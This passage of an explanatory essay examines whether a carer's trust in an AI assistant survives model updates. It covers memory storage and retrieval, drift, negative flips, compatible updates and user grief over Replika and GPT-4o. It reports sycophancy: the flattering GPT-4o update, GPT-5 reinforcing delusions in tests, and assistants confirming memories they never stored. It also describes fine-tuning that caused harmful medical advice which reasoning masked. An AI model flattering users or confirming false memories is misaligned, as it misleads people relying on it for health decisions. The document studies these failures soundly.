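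Ru presents these claims as predictions that nobody has yet tested directly, and warns against transferring the ranking of traits from human studies to AI. The related evidence on memory is mixed. In a 2013 experiment by Ruth Aylett and colleagues, an artificial agent moved between bodies. Its memory of earlier interaction affected how competent people thought it was but did not give them a strong sense that it was the same agent. Ru also cites earlier experiments by Strohminger and Nichols in which memories of a person's own life did matter to judgements of identity. Aylett's experiment also can't show how people would react to losing years of shared history, because participants spent only a few minutes with the agent in a laboratory.

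If Ru is right about compensation, feeling that a robot is still the same could be a poor guide to whether trust in it is warranted. A robot with the old voice and an accurate record of the past might seem the same to its owner even if its judgement had changed. The carer's assistant has no body, so she can judge it only by its behaviour and their shared history, and stored memory can reproduce much of that history however the assistant behaves.

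### What current products store

ChatGPT has two kinds of stored memory. Saved memories are separate items that last until the user deletes them. ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, but OpenAI warns that it doesn't retain every detail and that the details it uses can change as the system updates which ones to remember. The company advises people to use saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always remember, which for the carer would clearly include her father's penicillin allergy.

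Deleting a memory can take more than one step. If the carer deletes a chat, any saved memory that came from it remains. If she turns off the use of past chats, OpenAI schedules the information derived from them for deletion within 30 days, but the original chats stay in her history. Users can read a summary of what the system remembers, but a reply in *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, points out that the summary may be incomplete.

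Claude also carries information from earlier chats into new ones, and paying users can ask it to search past conversations, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. It organizes this memory by topic, and users can edit or delete each one, according to Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory*.

Stored memory usually outlasts a change of model, but the provider can replace the memory system too. Anthropic moved users to a new one in 2026 and let them export their old memory until September 9 in case anything was lost in the move. An assistant could therefore lose its record of the father's allergy even if its weights didn't change.

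Storing a fact doesn't guarantee that the system will use it. Some process has to choose which memories to supply with each message. Kim, a talking robot head built for research, shows one way of doing this, which Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues (2026) describe in *Not Forgotten*. The system compares the user's message with each stored memory *m* and ranks the memories by

*R*(*m*) = 50 × *sim*(*m*) + *S*(*m*),

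where *sim*(*m*) measures similarity of meaning from 0 to 1, and *S*(*m*) is higher for memories that are recent, often retrieved or emotional. The memories with the highest scores go into the model's instructions.

Suppose the carer asked Kim about an antibiotic. A note about the allergy, stored three months ago and never retrieved, would have an *S* of 0. If its similarity to her question were 0.60, it would score 30. A note about a bitter quarrel with her sister over the same illness, stored yesterday and retrieved twice since, could have an *S* of about 9.5. With a similarity of only 0.45, it would score 32 and rank above the allergy note. Commercial products may use different rules, but any system that selects memories can select the wrong ones.

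In OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT's factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. If those tests resemble ordinary use, ChatGPT still fails to recall about one fact in six.

### Whether memory raises trust

People may trust a machine more when it remembers them, at least at first. Aschenbrenner and colleagues asked 43 people, mostly students, for their names and five preferences, such as a favourite comfort food. A week later, each person watched two videos of a machine called Kim responding to the same six prompts. In one video, for example, Kim suggested ordering pizza, while in the other it suggested ramen because the participant had named it as a comfort meal. Participants rated the Kim that remembered their preferences as warmer and as 0.62 standard deviations more trustworthy.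 But they had only watched videos, and remembering a food preference is little evidence that a machine gives good advice on other subjects.

A much larger experiment, in which people talked to the system themselves, found no such advantage. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a questionnaire, and a third group's received neither. Participants felt closer to the model each day and thought it more competent, at about the same rate in all three groups. Both groups with personalised models rated the responses as much more personal, so they had noticed the difference.

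The experiment also tested whether people relied on the model when they shouldn't. On the last day, participants had to propose plausible new uses for a household object, and some of the AI's suggestions were impossible. Participants whose model had memory accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than those whose model had none. They accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, which would suggest better-placed trust if the result held up. But that result was exploratory and not corrected for multiple comparisons, and five days of assigned topics are weak evidence about a case like the carer's year.

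Akbulut and colleagues also describe a 2025 trial by Hannah Rose Kirk and co-authors, in which access to past chats led people to see the AI more as a friend than as a tool but did not make it more appealing. RECALLbot, a chatbot described in *MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind* (2026), did raise trust, but it combined memory with its own disclosures and user controls, so memory may not have been the cause.

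Memory may matter more for keeping trust than for creating it. In *GROW* (2026), students who used an AI coach for their personal goals described it as robotic or inattentive when their trust broke down, complaining that it failed to follow up on what they had told it. But people don't perceive an AI's memory accurately. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) found that people who enjoyed one session perceived more memory in the next, so a user who likes her assistant may credit it with knowing her better than it does.

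None of these results shows that memory made the advice more reliable. It can, since an assistant with a record of the allergy is less likely to recommend penicillin. But stored information can also make advice worse. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on messages designed to elicit agreement with the user. It counted agreement as a fault only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of such agreement by about 7 percentage points. A long, impersonal analytical text lowered the rate slightly, so the added length doesn't explain the increase.

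The profiles described invented people, and a live product might use only a few remembered facts, so the effect in ordinary use could be smaller or larger. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) linked memory profiles to more agreement in some models but found no such increase in Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1. Still, the carer has reason to separate the facts she wants her assistant to remember from the opinions she would like it to share. Knowing which drugs her father takes makes its advice safer, but a note that she dreads taking him to hospital might make it more likely to agree that they can wait.

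### What a stored record can restore

A good record can restore much of the assistant's knowledge of the carer's life. It can also save her from repeating corrections, though current systems often fail at this. *PAIR* (2026) reports interviews with users of that companion. Nine participants described corrections that didn't last or said they had eventually stopped making them. Another had to "list it all over again" after a conversation earlier the same day.

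A record is less useful for holding anyone to what was said. A friend's memory helps in a dispute partly because the other person can't edit it. The carer can delete a note of something the assistant told her or add a note of something it never said, and the system may revise the notes it made from her chats without her asking. The original conversations are better evidence, so if she wanted to complain to the provider about the late dose, she would need the transcript rather than the assistant's summary.

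She would also need an assistant that contradicts her when she misremembers a past conversation. *OP-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for assistants with memory, tests for a fault it calls "memory-level sycophancy", in which a model confirms a memory that isn't in its store. If the carer wrote "You told me in March that a late dose was fine", an assistant with this fault would agree even if it had no record of saying so. If she said the same to her neighbour and he remembered the conversation, he could tell her that he hadn't said it.

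Even an accurate record passes on conclusions more easily than the judgement behind them. In Ru's example, a system learns over a long history how to console a user, then compresses what it learned into the fact that the user likes to be comforted. Suppose that in February the assistant told the carer not to worry about a bruise, and the bruise turned out to be a bleed. She told it never to reassure her like that again, and the system stored a note that she prefers direct answers. A successor that reads the note may be blunt with her about everything and still tell her not to worry about the next bruise.

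## What experience with one version shows about the next

When the system is updated, the carer wants to know how the new version will answer. Her experience with the old one is useful for this only if the two answer similarly. Since 2023, researchers have been measuring how much versions differ, but most have used test questions rather than a year of advice about one man, so their results apply to her case only indirectly.

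### Changed behaviour and lost ability

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (2023), the best-known early comparison, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% in three months, a result cited in *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026).

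Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become worse at programming. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the output from running even when the code was correct. They raised a similar objection to a test in which GPT-4 had to say whether numbers were prime. All the numbers were prime, and the March version nearly always answered yes while the June version nearly always answered no. This change in its usual guess doesn't show that GPT-4 had lost any mathematical ability.

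This criticism matters less to the carer than to a programmer. Suppose a new version can still explain, when asked, that sudden confusion in an old man may mean an infection, but no longer mentions this unprompted. The carer is worse off even though the new version has lost no ability, because she came to rely on what the assistant did when she asked her usual questions.

*The Moving Target*, a later study that covered more models, tested three successive generations from each of four families of openly available chat models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). It used five benchmarks related to trustworthiness and worded the instructions for each in three ways, which gave 180 evaluations and 36,000 individual decisions. Scores changed between neighbouring generations by much more than they would have if the versions had not differed. The result held when the researchers left out any one benchmark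 or family. A good score therefore applies only to the version tested, and the next version needs its own evaluation.

Moral outlook may be steadier. Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, compared models on six platforms by their responses to short scenarios and found mostly stable moral profiles, with a few exceptions. M. Z. Naser (2026), however, traced changes in moral values across released editions of 14 models. The two findings are compatible because a profile averages over many scenarios. A model could give loyalty as much weight overall as its predecessor did and still give the carer a different answer about whether she owes her sister an apology.

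### Changes under an unchanged name

The clearest case of a model changing for the worse while keeping its name is the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more flattering. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) recounts that many users called the model unusable and that OpenAI withdrew the update after a week. A milder fault of the same kind might have lasted much longer.

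Kirgis and colleagues also found a large change in GPT-5. They had another language model play a trusting, suggestible user in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. Some conversations opened with a conspiracy theory and others with signs of mania. Graders marked each reply for harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and for helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help. The researchers ran these tests in early October 2025 and compared the results with those from an earlier project, SpiralBench, which had used the same 14 openings and the same model name in mid-August.

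In August, harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one. In October, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by about 2.6 to one on the human graders' scores. The comparison between the two months relied on a version of GPT-5 as the grader, and 14 conversations is a small sample. But GPT-4o, which both projects also tested, scored about the same both times, which makes it less likely that a difference between the projects caused the reversal.

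The name they tested, gpt-5-chat-latest, is an alias that OpenAI points at whichever release of GPT-5 ChatGPT currently uses, so the tests may have picked up that month's retraining of GPT-5 Instant to recognise distress. The change was also an improvement, so a user who had learned in August that GPT-5 would go along with almost anything would have been too suspicious of it by October.

Averages can hide changes that matter to someone who knows an assistant well. Within ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help at similar rates over the test conversations, but GPT-4o did so most often around the fourth turn and less often after that, while GPT-5 did so more often as the conversation went on. A user who had learned from GPT-4o to expect such suggestions early, if at all, might wrongly feel reassured when GPT-5 made none in the first few turns.

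Companies commonly keep a model's name while changing the version behind it. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that Google's automatically updated names for its Gemini models always lead to the latest stable release, and that DeepSeek has used the name deepseek-chat for a series of versions. Developers can often avoid this by requesting a dated release, but people who chat in an app usually can't.

### Fixed weights and changing answers

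Even a dated release can behave differently from one day to the next. Computers round the results of the billions of multiplications and additions that produce a model's answer. The rounding depends on the precision of the arithmetic, the program that runs the model, and how many users' requests the program processes together. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (Wu and Xu, 2026) shows that each of these can change which token a model produces, even when the weights are identical. The changes occur mainly where two tokens are almost equally likely. Once one token differs, the rest of the answer may differ too.

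The two tokens might only be "call" and "ring", in which case the difference doesn't matter. But they could also be the first words of "Wait until morning" and "Ring now". If the old version was almost equally likely to give either answer, the carer may have learned which one it happened to give rather than any settled tendency.

Most deployments seem fairly steady over short periods. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports a test of 14 deployments on two days. For 13 of them, answers varied no more between the days than within each day. The exception was Gemini 3.8 Flash. Within each day, it gave the same label to a given prompt in all five runs, but its label changed between the days for one or two prompts, depending on how the researchers accessed the model. The model's identifier had not changed.

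The same researchers ran an open model, Gemma 4 31B, on their own machine, with a setting that removes the effect of processing requests together. All 700 outputs over two days were identical, character for character. So the variation isn't inherent in language models, and a company that wanted to could prevent much of it.

Some changes come from faults. Chishti and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic described three bugs that had degraded Claude Sonnet 4. One sent up to 16% of requests to the wrong place, and another put stray characters into the output. The bugs were not in the model's weights, but a user who received the bad answers could not have known that.

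Outsiders can easily mistake such faults, or chance, for an update. When Chishti and colleagues asked Sonnet 4 for the same piece of database code on consecutive days, the first version passed all their tests and the second failed a security test, so they suspected an unannounced update. But they ran each prompt only three to five times, by hand, and the same prompt passed in some runs and failed in others.

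*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) is open to a similar doubt. Liu used GPT-4o to judge another model's answers and measured how far its preferences from one kind of task carried over to another. The effect was strong in all eight runs in May and absent from all eight in June, although the dated model name was the same. Liu attributed the change to a silent update. However, Liu had reached GPT-4o through an intermediary, and the effect returned at full strength in late June through a different intermediary. A fault at the first intermediary would explain these results at least as well as an update.

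Larger studies have found drift too. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) ran 1.35 million trials of moral dilemmas on ten recent models. Huang found that behaviour changed while the model identifier stayed the same, and treats the date of a model's answers as part of what the study measured.

It is also hard to establish that nothing has changed. In *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (2026), researchers repeated an earlier experiment on a commercial model with new games and got the same result. They still couldn't tell whether the later period had made a difference, because the original experiment had only 60 games and no amount of new data could make up for that. The carer has the same problem once the provider retires the old version, because she can't ask it anything more to make her record of it more precise.

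### How small a change can a test detect?

Anyone comparing two versions needs to know how much the results of two tests of one unchanged version would differ. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, built a test around this requirement. One part measures self-interest, by which Kaplan means whether a model turns down resources, access or influence that its task doesn't require. This part has 30 questions, each in six wordings, and every model answered all 180 wordings twice.

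Two samples from the same model typically differed by about three percentage points by chance. The test would detect a real change four times out of five if the change was at least about three points for a model that almost always gave the good answer, or at least 6.5 to 11 points for models that gave it less consistently. Halving these figures would take four times as many questions.

Kaplan then deliberately changed two small open models by training them further on 6,000 medical questions, some with subtly harmful answers and the rest with correct ones. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can either reason before it answers or reply at once. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between its share of good answers on the self-interest questions and that of a copy trained only on correct advice. It also shows how often the model gave harmful answers to new medical questions.

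| Harmful share of training answers | Self-interest, with reasoning | Self-interest, without reasoning | Harmful medical answers, with reasoning | Harmful medical answers, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

When three-quarters of its training answers were harmful, the model looked normal as long as it reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, the same model gave harmful medical advice in 42% of cases. Kaplan suggests that this training, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed the model's immediate answers, and that reasoning allowed its original safety training to take effect.

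These figures show how a test or a user can miss a change in a model. They don't estimate how much ordinary updates change one, because no provider sets out to train its assistant on bad medical advice. The carer's provider may send one of her questions to a model that reasons at length and the next to a quicker one, or shorten the reasoning to save money. If most of the good answers she received came after long reasoning, they are weak evidence about the quality of quick answers.

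Kaplan's work also gives a reason to distrust overall scores. In a preliminary run across seven kinds of behaviour, the fully harmful training lowered the combined score by 2.6 points, which could have been chance, but the self-interest score within it fell by about 18 points.

### Better on average, worse on some questions

A negative flip is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. Suppose the old version answers 900 of 1,000 medical questions correctly and the new one answers 950 correctly. The new version might have corrected 50 old mistakes and made no new ones, or it might have corrected 80 and introduced 30. Its score would be 950 either way, but in the second case a user who relied on the old version for one of those 30 questions would now get a wrong answer.

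Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define the negative flip rate as

NFR = *P*(new version wrong | old version right).

In the example, this is 30/900, or about 3.3%. The study covered updates in the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, using six benchmarks of multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. For instance, Qwen 2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey. On one programming benchmark, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125 problems, and each new version failed between 10 and 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved.

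Sheng and Lu tested whether they could predict which answers would go wrong. Some of their warning signs were measures of a single version, such as its confidence in its answer. Others were comparisons of the two versions, such as the drop in the old answer's probability under the new weights. The new version's confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparisons helped more often on harder mathematics and programming. No sign worked best for every task or every update, and combining several comparisons seldom did better than using the best one alone.

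They also found that the old version's uncertainty did not fully explain the flips. So the carer can't protect herself just by remembering which questions the old assistant was uncertain about, because the new one may get a question wrong that the old one answered with confidence.

A company could use these signs to send risky questions back to the old version, as Sheng and Lu demonstrated in a simple form, but it would have to keep both versions running. The signs also depend on probabilities inside the models, which ordinary users never see. The models in the study were small by current standards, with seven to nine billion parameters, and answered without a separate reasoning phase, so larger ones may flip more or less often.

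### What 200 old answers are worth

The carer's experience can still be evidence about a new version if she allows for the chance that something has changed. Suppose she has checked 200 of the old version's answers and found 196 of them good. If she began with no idea of its success rate and treated every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, her estimate for its next answer is

(196 + 1)/(200 + 2) = 197/202 ≈ 0.975.

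Now the new version arrives. Suppose she thinks there is a probability of 0.8 that the relevant dispositions have carried over, so that her old estimate still applies. Otherwise she knows nothing about the new version, and her estimate goes back to 0.5. Her estimate for its first answer is then

0.8 × 0.975 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.88.

After the update, she should put the chance of a bad answer at about one in eight, up from about one in 40. The new version may be excellent, but she doesn't yet know that.

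She can learn more by checking its first answers. If its dispositions carried over, the probability of ten good answers in a row is about 0.783. If she is starting afresh, it is 1/11, or about 0.091. After ten good answers, Bayes' theorem therefore puts the probability of carry-over at

(0.8 × 0.783)/(0.8 × 0.783 + 0.2 × 0.091) ≈ 0.97.

Her estimate for the next answer is then about 0.975 again. Someone with no experience of the old version who saw the same ten answers would estimate only 11/12, or about 0.917, so her year with the old version is still of some use. But if two of the ten answers had been bad, the probability of carry-over would have fallen to about 0.52.

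The figure of 0.8 is invented, and none of the studies of change between versions gives a better one. The next table shows how much the choice matters.

| Probability of carry-over at the start | Estimate for the first new answer | Probability of carry-over after ten good answers | Estimate for the eleventh answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.975 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.970 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.957 |

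The choice makes a large difference on the first morning but only a small one after ten good answers. This suggests that the carer, who stopped checking in spring, should resume checking just after an update.

### Rare questions and mild faults

The calculation treats all her questions as alike, which can badly mislead her. Suppose the new version fails only on questions about late doses of medicine, and she asks one in about one in a hundred consultations. The chance that she asks no such question in ten consultations, and so sees nothing wrong, is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. To have a 95% chance of asking at least one, she would need about 299 consultations, which is more than she had with the old version in a year.

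She had little evidence about late doses even before the update. Among 200 consultations she would expect about two such questions. If the old version answered both well, and she counted only those two, the same formula would give (2 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 0.75. Good answers about other medicines should raise that somewhat, but it is hard to say by how much. The estimate of 0.975 was an average over all her questions, most of which were easier.

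The calculation also assumes that the dispositions either carry over completely or give her no information about the new version. A slightly worse successor is more likely than this assumption suggests, and harder to notice. Suppose that if the dispositions have not carried over, the new version gives a good answer 90% of the time. It would then have about a 35% chance of giving ten good answers in a row (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), so seeing ten would raise the probability of carry-over from 0.8 to only 0.90, instead of 0.97.

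Safety engineers face this problem when they replace the software in a braking system or a reactor's shutdown system. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-Be-Better One* (Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2020) shows that engineers can overestimate the new software's safety if they use their estimate for the old software as a cautious starting point and then add the results of new tests. This can happen even when they are certain the new software is better.

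Suppose engineers think the old software is equally likely to fail once in 1,000 uses or once in 10. They are certain that the new software is at least as good. If the old software fails once in 10 uses, the new software fails once in 50. Otherwise, it fails once in 1,000, like the old software. They test the new software 50 times and it never fails.

If the engineers start from their estimate for the old software, 50 successes almost rule out a failure rate of one in 10, and they conclude that the new software will fail about once in 650 uses. But the test is much weaker evidence against a failure rate of one in 50, since software with that rate passes 50 tests about 36% of the time. The correct estimate is about one failure in 160 uses. The improvement made the fault less severe, so testing is less likely to reveal it.

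The carer can at least test the model on rare questions before they come up. She can ask about a missed dose at any time, without waiting for her father to miss another. Chishti and colleagues recommend that businesses test systematically by writing down what the model must do, grouping test questions by the kind of harm a failure would cause, and rejecting an update that falls short in any group. The carer's version might be ten questions about head injuries, missed tablets and sudden confusion, with answers that a pharmacist or nurse has already confirmed. She would learn much less about the cases that could hurt her father from ten everyday questions. She should word her questions as she would on a bad night, since even a single version can give a different verdict when the wording changes.

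### Updates that fit what users have learned

Some researchers have asked what an update must preserve for a user's experience to remain a safe guide. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) begins with a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and over a year the doctor learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with one that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. If they make up a tenth of her cases and account for all the errors, the new system is wrong about one in five of them.

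Their definition of a compatible update has two ingredients. Let *m*(*x*) be true when the user trusts the system on case *x*, and let *A*(*x*, *u*) be true when *u* is an appropriate action in that case. If *h*₁ is the old version and *h*₂ the new one, the update is compatible with what this user has learned if and only if, for every *x*,

[*m*(*x*) and *A*(*x*, *h*₁(*x*))] ⇒ *A*(*x*, *h*₂(*x*)).

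The new version must be right wherever the old version was right and the user trusted it. It may use different words or recommend a different action, as long as the action is appropriate. It may also make new mistakes where the user never trusted the old version. If the carer always took questions about money to her brother, the new version could be worse at those questions without misleading her.

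A compatible update doesn't have to correct old mistakes. If the old version was wrong about grapefruit juice and the carer believed it, a compatible successor can repeat the error. Compatibility means that her trust won't lead her into new mistakes, but it doesn't mean that her trust was warranted.

A provider can't track where each of its users trusts the system, so Bansal and colleagues also define a stricter condition that ignores *m*(*x*). It requires the new version to be right wherever the old one was. An update that meets it is compatible for every user, but few updates will. They therefore measure how close an update comes, with the score

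*C*(*h*₁, *h*₂) = (number of cases both versions get right)/(number of cases the old version gets right).

This is one minus the negative flip rate. The medical update that introduced 30 new mistakes would score 870/900, or about 0.967.

To see whether compatibility affects people's decisions, Bansal and colleagues hired online workers to play a game with an AI partner called Marvin. The workers sorted 150 objects into defective and sound. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's recommendation or give up the chance of a reward to get the correct answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a worker who always accepted would earn nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn when Marvin was wrong, for example whenever an object was both blue and square.

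Halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some workers, the update only narrowed the set of objects Marvin got wrong, for example from blue squares to small blue squares. For others, it introduced errors on objects Marvin had previously gotten right. The first group did better after the update, but the second had to relearn when to trust Marvin, so they did worse than workers whose Marvin had not changed.

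The payoffs help explain this. A worker who knew exactly when Marvin erred would earn an average of 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it. Accepting a wrong answer from Marvin costs 16 cents, so one such mistake in 80 objects would cancel the gain from the update.

The game's players had an easier task than the carer has. They saw at once whether each decision had been right, and a simple rule described all of Marvin's mistakes. They could relearn the rule within a few dozen rounds. The carer may learn about a mistake weeks later or never, and no such rule describes her assistant's mistakes. But she can ask it for reasons and consult a nurse, which the players couldn't do.

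Bansal and colleagues also found that ordinary retraining doesn't produce compatible updates. They trained simple classifiers to predict repeat offences, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, using 200 examples for the first versions and 5,000 for the new ones. The new classifiers were always better overall. But one that predicted deaths in hospital had a compatibility score of only 0.40, meaning it was wrong on 60% of the cases its predecessor had got right.

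Developers can train for compatibility directly. Training normally works by reducing a loss, *L*, a number that grows as the model's predictions get worse. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty, *D*, which counts the loss a second time on cases that the old version got right:

*L*_c = *L* + λ*D*.

A larger λ penalizes new mistakes more heavily on cases the old version got right. In the experiments, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility meant giving up more accuracy. The method depends on knowing which of the old version's answers were right. That is easy to establish for a loan, because the borrower either repays it or doesn't. But for advice on whether a confused old man can wait until morning for medical care, two good doctors might disagree about which answers the new version should preserve.

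## How people respond when a version changes

When a provider changes an AI system, some users grieve, and some complain that the system no longer understands them. The grief is evidence that users were attached to the old version, not that their trust in it was warranted, but researchers can test whether the complaints are true.

### Replika in February 2023

Replika is an app that gives each user an AI companion to treat as a friend, partner or spouse. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the app's maker, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka responded by removing erotic roleplay, a paid feature, for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted with their users now answered "let's change the subject".

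De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* that users didn't know why the change had happened or how long it would last. Moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines. On March 24, seven weeks after the order, Luka let people who had joined before February go back to their old companions.

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023 and used software to label their tone. Users wrote about 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day before the update, and about 60 positive and 141 negative posts a day after it. The negative share rose by 11 percentage points on average. It hardly changed over the same dates in 2022, and it fell slightly after a different Replika update in June 2023, so neither the time of year nor a general dislike of updates explains the rise.

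These figures don't show how many users became unhappier, because the number of posts also quadrupled, from 93 a day to 374. If the regular posters had kept writing exactly as before, only 42% of the other 281 daily posts would need to be negative to produce the observed totals. That is plausible if those posts came from people who visited the forum to complain.

The posts also express more than one kind of grievance. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had labelled as sad and found that 65 expressed sadness outright and 40 linked it to the complete loss of the user's Replika. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, and posts mentioning a refund rose from 3 to 321. A man who had paid $299.99 for a lifetime subscription could feel heartbroken, cheated, or both, and he would have had a fair complaint against Luka even if he felt nothing for his companion.

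### Replika and ChatGPT compared

In a 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, De Freitas and other colleagues compared this episode with OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o by GPT-5 in August 2025. According to Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, they analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, written in the 30 days before and after each update.

| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
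|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

The share of negative posts rose by 25 percentage points for Replika and 13 for ChatGPT. The stronger reaction fits Replika's purpose, since the app is made for close relationships and ChatGPT is a general assistant. But OpenAI had also advertised GPT-5 in advance, while Luka removed its feature without warning, and two cases aren't enough to separate these explanations. The rise for Replika was 11 points in the earlier analysis, so the sizes also depend on the method.

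The last row covers only posts that expressed a loss, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of Replika's users had mental health problems. De Freitas told Boles that the research captured people's language and was not a clinical assessment. He also expects Reddit users to react more strongly than the average person. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), a separate study of Reddit posts, found that using a companion app was associated with more expressions of grief in general, so grief in a companion forum needn't be a response to an update. The comparison of posts before and after each change partly addresses this problem.

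In both forums, users described the chatbot as "gone" or as "someone else". But people can feel that way because they miss a tone of voice, because the advice has got worse, or because the company has broken its word.

### What companion users feel, and what they can count on

Replika users reported their feelings directly in two surveys in the 2024 preprint. In the first, 101 people from Reddit forums rated eight relationships, including those with a colleague, a close friend, a close relative and a favourite brand. They felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a close relative. They also agreed more strongly that they could count on Replika "when things go wrong".

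That last answer is about felt trust as well as attachment. It may have been accurate for users who meant only that Replika would always be there to talk late at night. But Luka, the company behind Replika, could change the companion's behavior in a day, which no company can do to a close friend. The participants also felt about as close to their colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, which suggests they were more solitary than most people.

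The second survey helps to separate attachment from ordinary disappointment. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things no longer existed. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated how much they would mourn each loss, giving 64 for Replika, 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. They expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favourite app or car as by losing Replika. Replika differed from these products in how much they expected to mourn it. People can mourn something without having relied on it.

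Users also differ over what they lose when a companion AI shuts down. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) summarises research by Jaime Banks on the closure of the companion app Soulmate, which users variously described as a deletion, a departure or a death. Some thought of their companion as a character that could move between apps and tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who thought it belonged only to Soulmate grieved as if for someone who couldn't come back.

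### Going back to the old companion

De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment with 320 users of various companion apps to find out what causes such reactions. Each participant imagined an update to their companion. Half read that it thought and acted as before, and half read that it had become cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Some in each half also read that the company would let them return to the original version. Participants then rated how much they would mourn, from 0 to 100.

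| Imagined companion after the update | No option to go back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Cold and rejecting | 50.6 | 39.0 |

The option to switch back reduced mourning for the cold companion by about 12 points, but mourning was still more than twice as high as for an unchanged companion. Participants who had the option still thought the cold companion's identity had changed. This makes sense if they were rating the current companion, which would stay cold until they switched back.

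In the top row, where nothing had changed, offering the old companion nearly doubled mourning. The researchers suggest that the offer made people suspect a hidden difference. If so, a provider that offers an old version as reassurance may make some users doubt a new one that behaves the same way.

In another experiment, 302 companion users imagined an improved version of an AI companion. One group imagined that it understood language and emotion better. The other imagined that it could talk with more people at once, and learned that it was now talking with over 8,000 other users and was deeply in love with over 600 of them. Both groups agreed that the new version was technically more capable.

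| Imagined update | Identity seen as changed (0–100) | Mourning (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 18.4 | 13.9 |
| Better understanding | 45.7 | 21.4 |
| Conversations and love affairs with many others | 57.2 | 40.0 |

Nothing in the last scenario made the companion less accurate or less honest. A user who relied on it for sound advice about her job would have no new reason to doubt that advice, but she might still be hurt. People saw it as less fully the same companion even after the straightforward improvement. So neither mourning nor a sense of changed identity is a reliable sign that a system has become less trustworthy.

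These experiments asked people to imagine an update from a few lines of text, which can't reproduce a year of conversations. They also didn't measure trust. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that a consistent persona allows trust because it lets users predict how the companion will react, but they didn't test this. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) cites a study by Zhu and co-authors that did report reduced trust and grief-like reactions after companions changed their behaviour.

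### The several endings of GPT-4o

The best-documented protest over a general-purpose model concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew in stages. The company set separate dates for ChatGPT users and for developers using its API, an interface for building models into other software.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
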